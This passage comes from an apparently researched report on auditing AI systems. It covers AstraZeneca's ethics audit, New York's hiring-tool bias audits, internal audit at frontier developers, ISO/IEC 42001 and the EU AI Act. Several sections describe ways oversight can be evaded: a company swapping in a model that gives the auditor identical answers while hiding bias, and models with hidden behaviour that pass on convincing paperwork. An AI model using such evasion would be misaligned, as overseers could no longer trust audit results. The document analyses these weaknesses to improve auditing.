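
Their main remedy is better documentation of the model's purpose and data. Where records are missing, the auditors can require the team to write them, or write them themselves. This helps the next audit but weakens the current one, because records written afterwards may describe what people wish they had done. Auditors who write the documents are also checking their own work.

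### Fourteen weeks at AstraZeneca

AstraZeneca, a pharmaceutical company with about 76,000 employees, published its principles for data and AI in November 2020. They require systems to be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and "human-centric and socially beneficial". In late 2021 the company underwent an audit against these principles. Mökander and Floridi followed the preparations and the audit for 12 months, joining meetings and interviewing 18 people, for *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022). AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, which they disclose as a possible source of bias.

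A professional services firm, whose name is confidential, conducted the audit, and AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated it. The work took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours. The auditors reviewed how the company governed AI overall and then examined selected projects in more depth. They interviewed managers and developers and read samples of documents to find out, for example, how a team had collected and cleaned its data.

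Even the in-depth reviews did not cover source code or datasets or test any model's output, so they were tests of controls. One employee, surprised that the questions were about assumptions and paperwork, told the researchers, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

Mökander and Floridi report findings about AstraZeneca as an organisation and give no verdicts on individual systems. Some parts of the company still did not know about the document that turned the principles into rules. Research staff tended to think of risk as harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts, so the two groups might mean different things by a "high risk" rating.

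AstraZeneca also struggled to decide what counted as AI. Internal auditors worried that a narrow definition would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians feared extra bureaucracy for long-established methods. The company settled on a list of examples. The rules covered an automated test that helped assign patients to groups in a clinical trial, but not a routine statistical test in data analysis.

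This was practical, but it did not produce an inventory of AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business to identify projects for the in-depth reviews. The people under audit at AstraZeneca therefore helped to choose the sample, whereas an auditor of payments can choose one from the ledger. Good results for the chosen projects would provide little evidence about those that nobody had put forward.

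Suppliers were another obstacle. When the auditors asked about the training data for a system that involved an outside partner, an employee replied, "We don't have access to that data." Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company applies its rules only to systems built in-house, staff may send the riskier projects to suppliers. They recommend adding ethical criteria to the existing purchasing process.

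The audit had some effect, because managers discussed the principles with their teams and business areas set up procedures in time for it. Mökander and Floridi defend its method, arguing that reviewing processes requires less confidential information than reviewing code and can improve systems that the company has yet to build. They accept that such audits cannot verify the effects of systems that keep learning in a changing environment. The limitation seems broader, because without running a model or examining its past decisions, the auditors could not have known whether even a model that had stopped learning treated people fairly.

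### Missing records in two working systems

Auditors who ask for technical records may find that nobody kept them. In *Pragmatic auditing*, Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) tried an audit procedure on two real systems. One recommends settings for calibrating a safety component, and an engineer chooses among them. The other is the vision system of GARMI, a research robot for assisting elderly people. The robot stops if it sees an expression of pain during a rehabilitation exercise.

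The auditors divided each project into formulation, data, model and deployment, and asked for the documents and the responsible people at each step. Their published notes show large gaps:

| Record | Calibration system | Care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and intended users | Available | Available |
| Measures of performance | Not known | Success rates from testing and validation |
| Data specification | Not known | Produced after each stage |
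| Data curation | Not known | Not yet applied |
| Model specification, training and validation | Not known | Not applicable yet |
| Log of operation | Missing | Not applicable yet |

The calibration system was almost ready for the market, and some of the data and models from its development were no longer accessible. The auditors had intended to focus partly on how the team managed the model, but every entry under that heading is "not known". The robot project, by contrast, was too new to have produced the records. Benbouzid and colleagues conclude that auditors should check whether a system is auditable before planning the audit, and should start talking to developers early.

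The missing log mattered most for the calibration system. The engineer's choice was supposed to be a control on the model, but nobody recorded which setting the engineer picked, so the auditors couldn't tell whether engineers were exercising judgement or accepting the first recommendation. Benbouzid and colleagues suggest logging the choices and running a trial with the recommendations shuffled. If engineers still picked the top setting when a better one was further down, their approval would do little to control the model. The trial would directly test whether human oversight works, and auditors could run it without understanding the model.

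The auditors also relied heavily on the developers' specifications. Checking a system against these can show where it falls short of them, but can't reveal dangers the developers never considered. Benbouzid and colleagues therefore encourage auditors to design additional tests of their own, although this makes audits harder to compare.

### The three lines model

The auditors in the 2020 procedure give their findings to company leaders and the product team. In corporate governance, "internal audit" has a narrower meaning. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) uses the term for a department that is independent of senior management and reports to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee. The department assesses whether the company manages risk effectively.

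The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global association, describes this arrangement in its three lines model. The first line is the teams that provide the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line includes functions such as risk management and compliance, which help, monitor and challenge those teams. Internal audit is the third line and takes no part in running the business. In a bank, a credit model's developers would usually be in the first line and its validators in the second.

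Directors need the third line because most of them work part-time and depend on executives for information. The chief risk officer might tell the board that a new AI model poses little danger. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that assessment, for example by reporting that the company never tested for one kind of danger, or that the people who built the model also judged the test results. Schuett suggests that internal auditors could attend the meetings where staff interpret safety tests, and that employees could bring concerns to the auditors in confidence.

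Schuett found no public sign that any frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) had an internal audit function. The ratings in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (July 2025) suggest little had changed. One developer scored 25% for having an internal audit function involved in AI governance, and the others scored zero. The same companies scored between 10% and 75% for involving external auditors.

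### What internal audit could examine at a frontier developer

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has since given developers a reason to reconsider. Companies that sign it must assign responsibility for assuring the board that they manage the most serious risks adequately, though they can decide who does the work. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, set out the options in December 2025. They compare audits at three levels, and a combination of them:

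| Level | What the auditors examine | Cost | Friction with releases | Speed of decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities and the reliability of safeguards | High | High | High |
| System | Access controls, monitoring and response to incidents | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who decides on releases, and how the board oversees them | Low | Low | Low |
| All three | The whole chain from model to board | High | Medium | Low |

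The results of model-level audits go out of date fastest because attackers find new ways around safeguards and developers change the models. These audits also need scarce specialists and can delay a release. Committees and reporting lines change more slowly, and an auditor can examine them through interviews and documents.

The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the general pattern is plausible. It also gives companies a reason to prefer the audits that reveal least about the model. Gomez and colleagues recognise this danger and cite Equifax, the credit reporting company that suffered a large data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it had left known software flaws unrepaired. Their low rating for the decay of a combined audit seems optimistic, because sound reporting lines may help a company notice that a safety test is out of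 date but don't make the old result valid again.

Some of the suggested procedures connect governance to the model more closely. An auditor can compare a digital fingerprint of the weights that passed the safety tests with one of the weights in use, which shows whether the company released the model it tested. The auditor can also look for occasions when the safety policy stopped or changed a release. If there are none, it may be that no planned release conflicted with the policy, or staff may be ignoring it. The auditor can do both checks without understanding the weights, but they don't show whether the safety tests were adequate.

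Timing audits is also difficult. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days. A developer releasing at that rate would put out about three models between annual audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for governance, more frequent ones for the riskiest models, and rapid reviews after unexpected events. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, up to half the time between releases. Automated checks can run continuously on access logs and similar records, but the checks also need to be audited.

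### Inside access and dependence on the employer

Outside auditors of AI developers often have only black-box access. Raji and colleagues argue that internal auditors can also see training data and earlier versions of the model, and can report problems before the public uses it. This is an advantage, especially when the information would be dangerous to share. Gomez and colleagues propose letting a few technical auditors examine the most sensitive material in a secure environment that prevents copying. They say that if the company refuses access, the auditors should give only limited assurance and explain what they could not check.

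Access is useful only if the records exist and the auditors use them. At AstraZeneca, the internal audit department helped organise an audit in which nobody tested a model. Even the developers of the calibration system could not supply much of its history.

Internal auditors also depend on the company whose work they judge. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that these auditors share the company's interests, and warn that audits can become a way of managing its reputation. Schuett adds that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent. Few people are experts in both auditing and AI, so a developer may recruit auditors from its own technical teams. These auditors might then have to examine safeguards they helped design, unless the company makes them wait before auditing their old work.

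Gomez and colleagues think the best balance is to share the work between the company and outside specialists. The company's own head of internal audit would keep control of the plan and the most sensitive evidence, and the specialists would carry out some of the tests. This should bring in skills the company lacks and make it harder for managers to suppress a finding. But internal audit exists mainly to inform the board, so people outside the company would learn little unless the company published the results.

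Its value therefore also depends on what the board can do. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, has a different structure. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, reports that an independent trust can appoint most of its directors to protect the company's mission, while the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Stokel-Walker considers it an open question who could say no if the mission and commercial interests conflicted.

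## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

Internal auditors report to a company's board, so a job applicant rejected by a hiring program would not normally see their findings. In November 2021 New York City's council passed a law that requires employers to have outsiders audit such programs and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

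### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to programs that use statistics or machine learning to score, classify or recommend people for hiring or promotion. It covers jobs based at least part of the time at an office in the city, remote jobs attached to such an office, and employment agencies located there. The law covers screening as well as the final decision, so it can apply to a program that only picks which applications a recruiter reads. It does not cover a program that searches for possible candidates who have not applied.

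The program must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to cases where an employer relies on the program's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers rent the same program. The first gives its score 40% of the weight and nothing else more than 30%, so the law applies. The second gives the score 30% and an interview 40%, so it needs no audit.

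An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial stake in either. The employer or vendor can still pay for the audit. The city does not approve auditors.

The employer must publish a summary with the audit date, the data source, and the number of applicants and the results for each group. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request another selection process if one is available, but the employer does not have to offer one.

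The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year. They note that a discrimination case can cost far more, which gives an employer a reason not to find out whether its tool has a problem.

### The impact ratio

The auditor must compare results for men and women, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women. If the tool picks people, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who go forward. The impact ratio is then

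impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool selects 40 of the men and 28 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 28%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70. The men's is 1.00 by definition.

The law sets no pass mark. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits*. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. The women's ratio of 0.70 would fall below 0.8. But the City of New York tells employers that Local Law 144 requires no particular action after a bad result, so an employer could publish the 0.70, keep using the tool and still comply.

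The employer might still be breaking other laws against discrimination, which different agencies enforce. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), Illinois has amended a single statute so that, since January 2026, employers must give notice when they use AI and may not use it to discriminate.

A ratio also doesn't show how much of a gap could be due to chance. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap of 12 percentage points or more would still occur in about 7% of samples with 100 people in each group, but almost never with 1,000 in each group. The department does not require any particular level of statistical significance. In a small group, a single selection can change the ratio substantially. In the department's own worked example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been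 0.90.

Auditors may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they justify this and publish the group's numbers. This avoids misleading ratios, but Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), of the audit company Eticas.ai, argue in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that it omits some of the people the law is supposed to protect. Combining several years of data might work better for some groups, although the tool may have changed in that time.

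### Scores and the median

Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, and uses that share in place of the selection rate. If 55% of men and 45% of women score above the median, the women's impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82.

Few employers interview half of their applicants, however, and two groups can be level at the median but far apart near the top. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, constructed several examples. In one, the scores of both groups follow a bell curve centred on 50, but group A's scores lie close to 50 while group B's are more spread out. If the standard deviations are 6 and 14, the results at three cut-offs are:

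| Cut-off score | Group A above it | Group B above it | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95.2% | 76.2% | 0.80 |
| 50 (the median) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 60 | 4.8% | 23.8% | 0.20 |

The auditor would report a ratio of 1.00. But if the employer interviewed everyone who scored above 60, members of group B would be five times as likely to get an interview as members of group A.

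Filippi and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in real data on 77,460 candidates, whom a recruitment company had scored with ten models. The company's cut-off was 50 points out of 100. For one model, people of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the cut-off. The researchers compared the two measures by gender and by ethnicity for each model, making 20 comparisons in all. In three of them, the ratio was below 0.8 at the cut-off but not at the median, and in one the reverse was true.

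The median was therefore a fair guide most of the time in this company, but auditors don't have to rely on it. If an employer uses a fixed cut-off, the auditor can calculate the ratio at that cut-off. If it doesn't, Filippi and colleagues suggest averaging the ratio over all possible cut-offs. The city's rules set only a minimum, so auditors can add either figure.

### Turning the law into criteria

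The department prescribes the calculations but gives auditors little guidance on the rest of their work. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "criterion audit" modelled on financial assurance. The group is from BABL AI, the firm of co-author Shea Brown, and has used the method for audits under the New York law.

The auditor turns the law into a list of conditions that evidence can show to be met or not met. For Local Law 144 the list has 14 main criteria:

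| Part of the audit | Number of criteria | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 8 | What the tool is, where the data came from, what counts as selection, the impact ratios and their statistical significance |
| Governance | 3 | Someone is accountable for the risk of bias, has defined duties and has carried them out |
| Risk assessment | 3 | The company has completed an assessment, identified risks of bias and evaluated them properly |

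The company sends the auditor documents for each criterion, and the auditor checks whether they are accurate, for example by watching an employee repeat a calculation. The auditor then publishes a report with an overall opinion and a list of the criteria the company met, and certifies whether the tool passed.

The law explicitly requires only the statistics. Lam and colleagues added the other two parts because the statistics depend on the company's choices. They give the example of a program that lists candidates over several pages, where recruiters mostly contact those on the first page. If the company counts everyone on the list as selected, the impact ratio won't reflect any bias in who appears first. A good risk assessment would identify this problem, and the auditor could then challenge the definition of selection. The governance criteria are tests of controls, and here they support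 a substantive test instead of replacing it.

Under this method the company usually runs the statistical tests and the auditor verifies them. Lam and colleagues argue that auditors who ran the tests themselves might not judge them impartially. The concern is reasonable, but the arrangement makes the auditor more dependent on the company's data. None of the 14 criteria sets a minimum impact ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.70 could pass if the company had measured and disclosed it properly. A job applicant could easily misunderstand a statement that the tool had "passed" a bias audit.

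### How many employers published audits

Enforcement began in July 2023. About five months later, Wright and colleagues reported that 155 students, acting as job seekers, had searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. Eighteen employers (about 5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (about 3%) had posted a notice. Groves and colleagues found 19 published audits in the law's first six months, a count that appears in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024).

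These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the score carried too little weight for the law to apply. It might have posted the audit somewhere the students did not look, or commissioned an audit and kept the results private. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

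The results that employers did publish are also hard to interpret. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the reports from the students' search contained 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. The tools may have selected most groups at similar rates, but employers with worse results had a reason not to publish them and could often avoid publication by giving the tool slightly less weight. As in AstraZeneca's audit, the organisations being examined helped to choose the sample.

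Gerchick and colleagues kept searching until November 2024 and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits. About 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, had a published audit, although more than 98% used software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the difference does not measure how many companies broke it. The city keeps no public collection of audits, and some employers and auditors replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, which makes it hard to find out whether a tool has improved.

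Auditors have also had difficulties with the law. Gerchick and colleagues cite research by Groves and colleagues in which audit providers described problems getting the data they needed. The providers also worried that the law was so open to interpretation that a dishonest company could choose whatever data made its tool look best.

### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

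The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both write for DCI, a consulting firm that offers such audits to employers. One company could account for several of the 17 potential violations, so fewer than 17 of the 32 companies may have been at fault. All 32 came from researchers' lists of companies known to have published an audit, so the comparison does not cover employers that published none.

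The department had a written workbook for investigations and could have consulted the city's technology office, but DLA Piper reports that the department's staff used neither in these reviews, so the failure was in how they carried out the reviews rather than in the design.

The department also relied heavily on complaints. State auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Even if the helpline worked perfectly, the department might receive few complaints, because applicants seldom know whether an employer uses a hiring tool or how much weight the employer gives the tool's score.

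The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is not very reassuring, because most of the test complaints failed to reach the department. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, technical help with reviews, and checks that employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding unreported violations, and it did not commit to fully investigating the potential violations that the state had found.

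The city has since enacted *Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026), which requires a study and a public report on how these tools affect employees. The department's promises should improve its checks on published audits, but they do much less about employers that publish nothing, which still face little risk unless someone complains.

### What the ratios leave out

One strength of these audits is that they normally use the tool's decisions about real applicants, evidence that AstraZeneca's auditors lacked. But several features of the data can hide a large disparity.

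Auditors may combine records from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose the tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women at one employer, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.60. The vendor's other customers have 9,000 applicants of each sex, and the tool selects 3,600 of the men and 3,600 of the women. In the combined data the rates are 40% for men and 38.4% for women, so the ratio is 0.96. The first employer can publish that figure as long as it gave its own records to the auditor. The employers may have used the tool for different kinds of jobs, and an employer using it for the first time can rely entirely on other companies' records.

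Many applicants do not state their sex or ethnicity, and the city does not allow auditors to infer it. The auditor leaves these people out of the ratios and reports how many there were. For example, a tool might select 200 of 500 men and 170 of 500 women who answered the question, for a ratio of 0.85. Another 150 men and 150 women might leave it blank, with the tool selecting 60 of these men but only 30 of these women. With everyone included, the selection rates are 40% for men and 30.8% for women, and the ratio falls to 0.77. Gerchick and colleagues found that accounting for such missing data could bring the ratios for many of the audited tools below four-fifths. Their calculation shows what is possible, since nobody knows how the missing applicants fared.

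The auditor also depends on the employer or vendor to supply honest and complete records. The rules set no time period or region for the data, though the summary should explain any limits. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino doubted that the applicants in some published audits were from New York, because of the population figures reported. If there are too few real records, the auditor can use test data, such as invented applicants, but the department has set no standards for creating it.

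The New York rules do not require auditors to check the company's records against another source. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators pick a small random share of audited tools and run them again with the developers and auditors present. This seems an inexpensive improvement, because regulators would rerun only a few tools, but every company would know that its own might be chosen.

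Even with perfect data, the impact ratio does not measure how well the tool judges applicants. A program that chose people by tossing a coin would have a ratio close to 1.00 for every large group. To test whether the tool's scores are valid for the job, the auditor would have to compare them with how well people later performed, which employers know only for the people they hired. The required ratios also cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so an employer could publish ratios close to 1.00 for a tool that rejected most older or disabled applicants.

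### Querying a model that can change

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses the New York law as a case study and argues that auditors need at least black-box access, which would let them run the tool instead of relying only on old records. An auditor could then submit two applications that differed only in the applicant's name. If the scores differed, the tool would have caused the difference, whereas a difference in past selection rates may partly reflect who applied.

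Black-box access gives less protection if the company can change the model after the audit. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* In their setting, the company declares what type of model it uses, and the auditor then sends queries. Afterwards the company may switch to any other model of that type that gives the same answers to those queries. The answers must match because the auditor could repeat the queries. The auditor tries to choose queries that leave the company little room to change the gap between two groups' selection rates.

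They proved that if the model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the choice of queries makes no difference. Each answer reveals nothing about how the company might answer a different question later. All that matters is how many people from each group the auditor asks about, so no strategy can give a better guarantee than random sampling with the same numbers from each group. This is true even if the auditor chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. The range of gaps that remain possible has a width of

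2 − (share of group 1 queried + share of group 2 queried)

Suppose the possible applicants are 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the auditor queries the tool about 100 of each. The width of the range of possible gaps is 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8, or 180 percentage points. If the tool selects 40 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women, the auditor sees no gap. The company could then switch to a model that gives the same answers for those 200 applicants but selects all 900 of the other men and none of the other women. The selection rates would be 94% for men and 4% for women, a gap of 90 points, and repeating the original queries would not reveal it. A switch in the opposite direction could produce the same gap in favour of women.

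The proof covers yes-or-no decisions, two groups, and a finite set of possible applicants whose group the auditor knows. The auditor can only send queries, and the company cannot change its earlier answers. Godinot and colleagues extended the result to models that cannot fit every pattern, provided they can match any answers on a limited number of cases and still sort nearly everyone else by group. With simpler models, one answer can limit the others, so choosing queries carefully may help. In experiments on three datasets, more flexible models left more room for manipulation, while simple linear models left very little on the two larger datasets.

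The theorem shows what a dishonest company could do, not what companies usually do. Random sampling is still a sound way to estimate the gap in the model the auditor queried, but more queries of the same kind cannot prevent the company from switching models. Godinot and colleagues hope their work will persuade regulators to give auditors more than black-box access. An auditor with access to the weights could detect a switch using the fingerprint check that Gomez and colleagues suggest. Local Law 144 does not require this. Its rules call for a new audit every year and do not mention changes to the model in between, so a result can go out of date even if the company is honest, as it can with a bank's credit model.

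## Certifying the management system: ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

A New York bias audit covers the results of one hiring tool, but a business customer often wants to know whether a supplier manages all of its AI responsibly. Since December 2023, suppliers have been able to seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, intends the standard for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to set and pursue objectives. The certificate attests that the company has such a system, that it meets the standard's requirements and that staff follow it, whereas certification of an aircraft part covers what the part does.

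### The chain behind a certificate

ISO publishes standards but does not certify anyone. A certification body audits the company and issues the certificate, and an accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced its certificate in January 2025 and named Schellman as the certification body. The ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits Schellman. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* page lists UKAS, the British accreditation body, among those that accredit BSI to certify companies against the standard.

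This chain makes it harder for an incompetent firm to sell certificates, but only the company being certified has to test the model. The certifier mainly examines that company's procedures, and the accreditation body mainly examines the certifier's.

Certifiers of all management systems follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems (ISO, 2025). India's accreditation body, NABCB, reproduces both sets of rules in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, carry out their internal audits or outsource the certification audit. Each auditor needs at least four years' experience in information technology or data protection and at least one year's in work related to AI. This experience is probably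 enough to judge whether a test record is complete, but deciding whether the company ran the right test can take much more expertise.

Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier cannot audit adequately without that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the client arranges access.

### Two stages and a yearly visit

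The company first assesses its risks and the effects its AI could have on people. It then chooses controls, mostly from a list in the standard's Annex A, and records the choices in a statement of applicability. This document explains why the company included or excluded each control, according to the law firm MinterEllison's *What is AI assurance?* The standard does not mandate specific AI controls, as Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page points out, so two certified companies can have quite different ones. The certifier has to check that the statement covers all the significant risks within the certificate's scope.

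Tamura (2025), a manager at the certifier Schellman, describes the audit in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. In stage 1, the auditors spend one or two days reading the policies, the risk methods and the statement of applicability. Stage 2 follows four to 12 weeks later and takes from three days to nine or more. In this stage, the auditors check whether the company puts the documents into practice. According to ISO/IEC 42006, one aim of stage 2 is to confirm that the client "adheres to its own policies ...", which is close to the definition of a test of controls.

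Someone who did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate, which lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which Tamura says takes about a third of the original time and often relies on samples. Between visits, the rules require the company to report matters that could affect the management system, such as changes of ownership, key staff or scope. They do not mention the release of a new model. A developer could replace its main model several times between visits without changing the management system.

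### What the auditor asks about testing

Control A.6.2.4 in Annex A concerns the verification and validation of AI systems. Cyberday, a compliance software company, paraphrases it on its *A.6.2.4* page as a duty to document testing procedures and specify how and when staff must use them.

Suppose an insurer has an AI assistant that tells customers what their policies cover. Under the insurer's procedure, testers ask each new version 1,000 questions before release. At least 98% of the answers must agree with the policy documents, and a manager from outside the development team must sign the test report.

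The auditor checks that this procedure is current and has the right approval, then asks for a list of all the versions released that year and picks several. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), which accompany the alliance's own controls rather than ISO's, tell auditors to compare such a list with training logs and deployment records before taking a sample. This comparison would have helped at AstraZeneca, where the auditors depended on the business to put projects forward.

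For each chosen version, the auditor looks for a test report with a result, a date and a signature. An auditor writing in Teleport's *ISO 42001 Evidence* rejects any access review record that does not show who did the review, when, and against what. Teleport sells software that produces access records, so its article focuses on them, but the same requirement makes sense for test reports. Finally, the auditor interviews a tester, who might explain how the team marks the answers and what it did when a version scored only 96%.

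Certifiers must be able to gather evidence through interviews, observation and documents. They may also use other methods, but the rules do not require them to run the model.

### A failure with every record in order

The latest version of the assistant answers 985 of the 1,000 questions correctly. The manager signs the report, the auditor finds it, and the insurer keeps its certificate.

All the test questions stand alone, but 30% of real customers have long conversations with the assistant. Some of these customers insist that their policy must cover a loss, and the assistant eventually agrees. It gives a wrong answer in 1.5% of short conversations and 20% of long ones, so the overall rate is 0.7 × 1.5% + 0.3 × 20%, or about 7%. In a month with 10,000 conversations, about 700 customers get a wrong answer, instead of the 150 expected from the test results. The monitoring records show few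 complaints because most customers find out only when they make a claim.

Nobody falsified a record or skipped a step. Financial auditors would call this a deficiency in the control's design, not its operation. An experienced auditor might have noticed the missing conversations and challenged the insurer's risk assessment. But the auditor must tie each finding to a specific requirement, and A.6.2.4 leaves the choice of tests to the company.

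This kind of audit is better at finding missing controls. The Teleport auditor describes an organisation whose AI tool sent users a daily report on the status of its systems. On the day the auditor looked, the report made no sense, and nobody had noticed because nobody was responsible for checking it. The auditor would expect a certification audit to treat this as a major failure to meet the standard. The remedy was to have an engineer or data scientist review each report before it went out.

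### The certificates of frontier developers

At least two frontier developers hold the certificate. Anthropic announced that its AI management system was certified and did not name a model. On a separate page, it lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API through which other companies use its models. *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024) announced Google Cloud's certification in December 2024. Google Cloud gives the scope as Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. Both companies were first certified before ISO published the extra rules for certifiers. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) covers only a selection of security, privacy and government frameworks, so it does not show whether OpenAI is certified under ISO/IEC 42001.

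ServiceNow, a business software company, has a fuller scope statement. Its certificate covers only the management system supporting its AI products, in the company's roles as an AI producer and provider, and refers to a dated version of the statement of applicability. A customer would need that document as well as the certificate to know which controls the auditors examined.

Google Cloud says its products "are certified", which could lead a reader to think that someone had tested the Gemini app and approved its answers. To help prevent this misunderstanding, ISO/IEC 42006 requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products. EY CertifyPoint (2026) includes a broader disclaimer on a certificate it issued to Google under a different standard, ISO 9001 for quality management. The disclaimer states that, because the assessment relied on samples, the firm gives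 no assurance about how well the certified organisation performs.

A separate scheme for certifying AI products could still use the certificate to avoid repeating work, as ISO (2025) notes in its final draft of ISO/IEC 42006. The product certifier would then have to supply the evidence about the product itself.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires both kinds of evidence for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 17 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to have a quality management system. The provider must also prepare technical documentation on the AI system itself, including its design, training data, accuracy for particular groups of people, and dated and signed test reports. Under Article 9, the provider must define metrics and probabilistic thresholds before testing the system against them.

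A conformity assessment is the check that the provider has met these requirements. Article 43 determines who carries it out:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, education and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
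| Biometrics, in other cases | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices | Usually the notified body that assesses the product | 2 August 2028 |

A notified body is an outside assessor designated by an EU member state. The duties in the first three rows were originally due to begin in August 2026, and those in the last row in August 2027. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 set the later dates, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports.

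The provider of a hiring tool can therefore assess its own system under the EU AI Act, whereas New York requires an independent auditor for a much narrower check. The European assessment has to cover accuracy, security and human oversight, among other things. No outsider has to read the documentation before the tool goes on sale, but the authorities can ask for it. The insurer's assistant would probably not have to go through either procedure, because explaining a policy is not one of the high-risk uses.

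A notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data that its work requires. It can ask the provider to run more tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if it is not satisfied with the provider's. It can also get access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only after a reasoned request and once all other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient.

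These powers would allow the white-box examination that a certifier of management systems rarely attempts. Their weakness is that the assessor must use them in a set order, so a notified body that finds the documents convincing has no grounds for asking to see the weights. The documents could look convincing even if the model had hidden behaviour. The Act handles changes to the model better, because the provider must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the system needs a new assessment.

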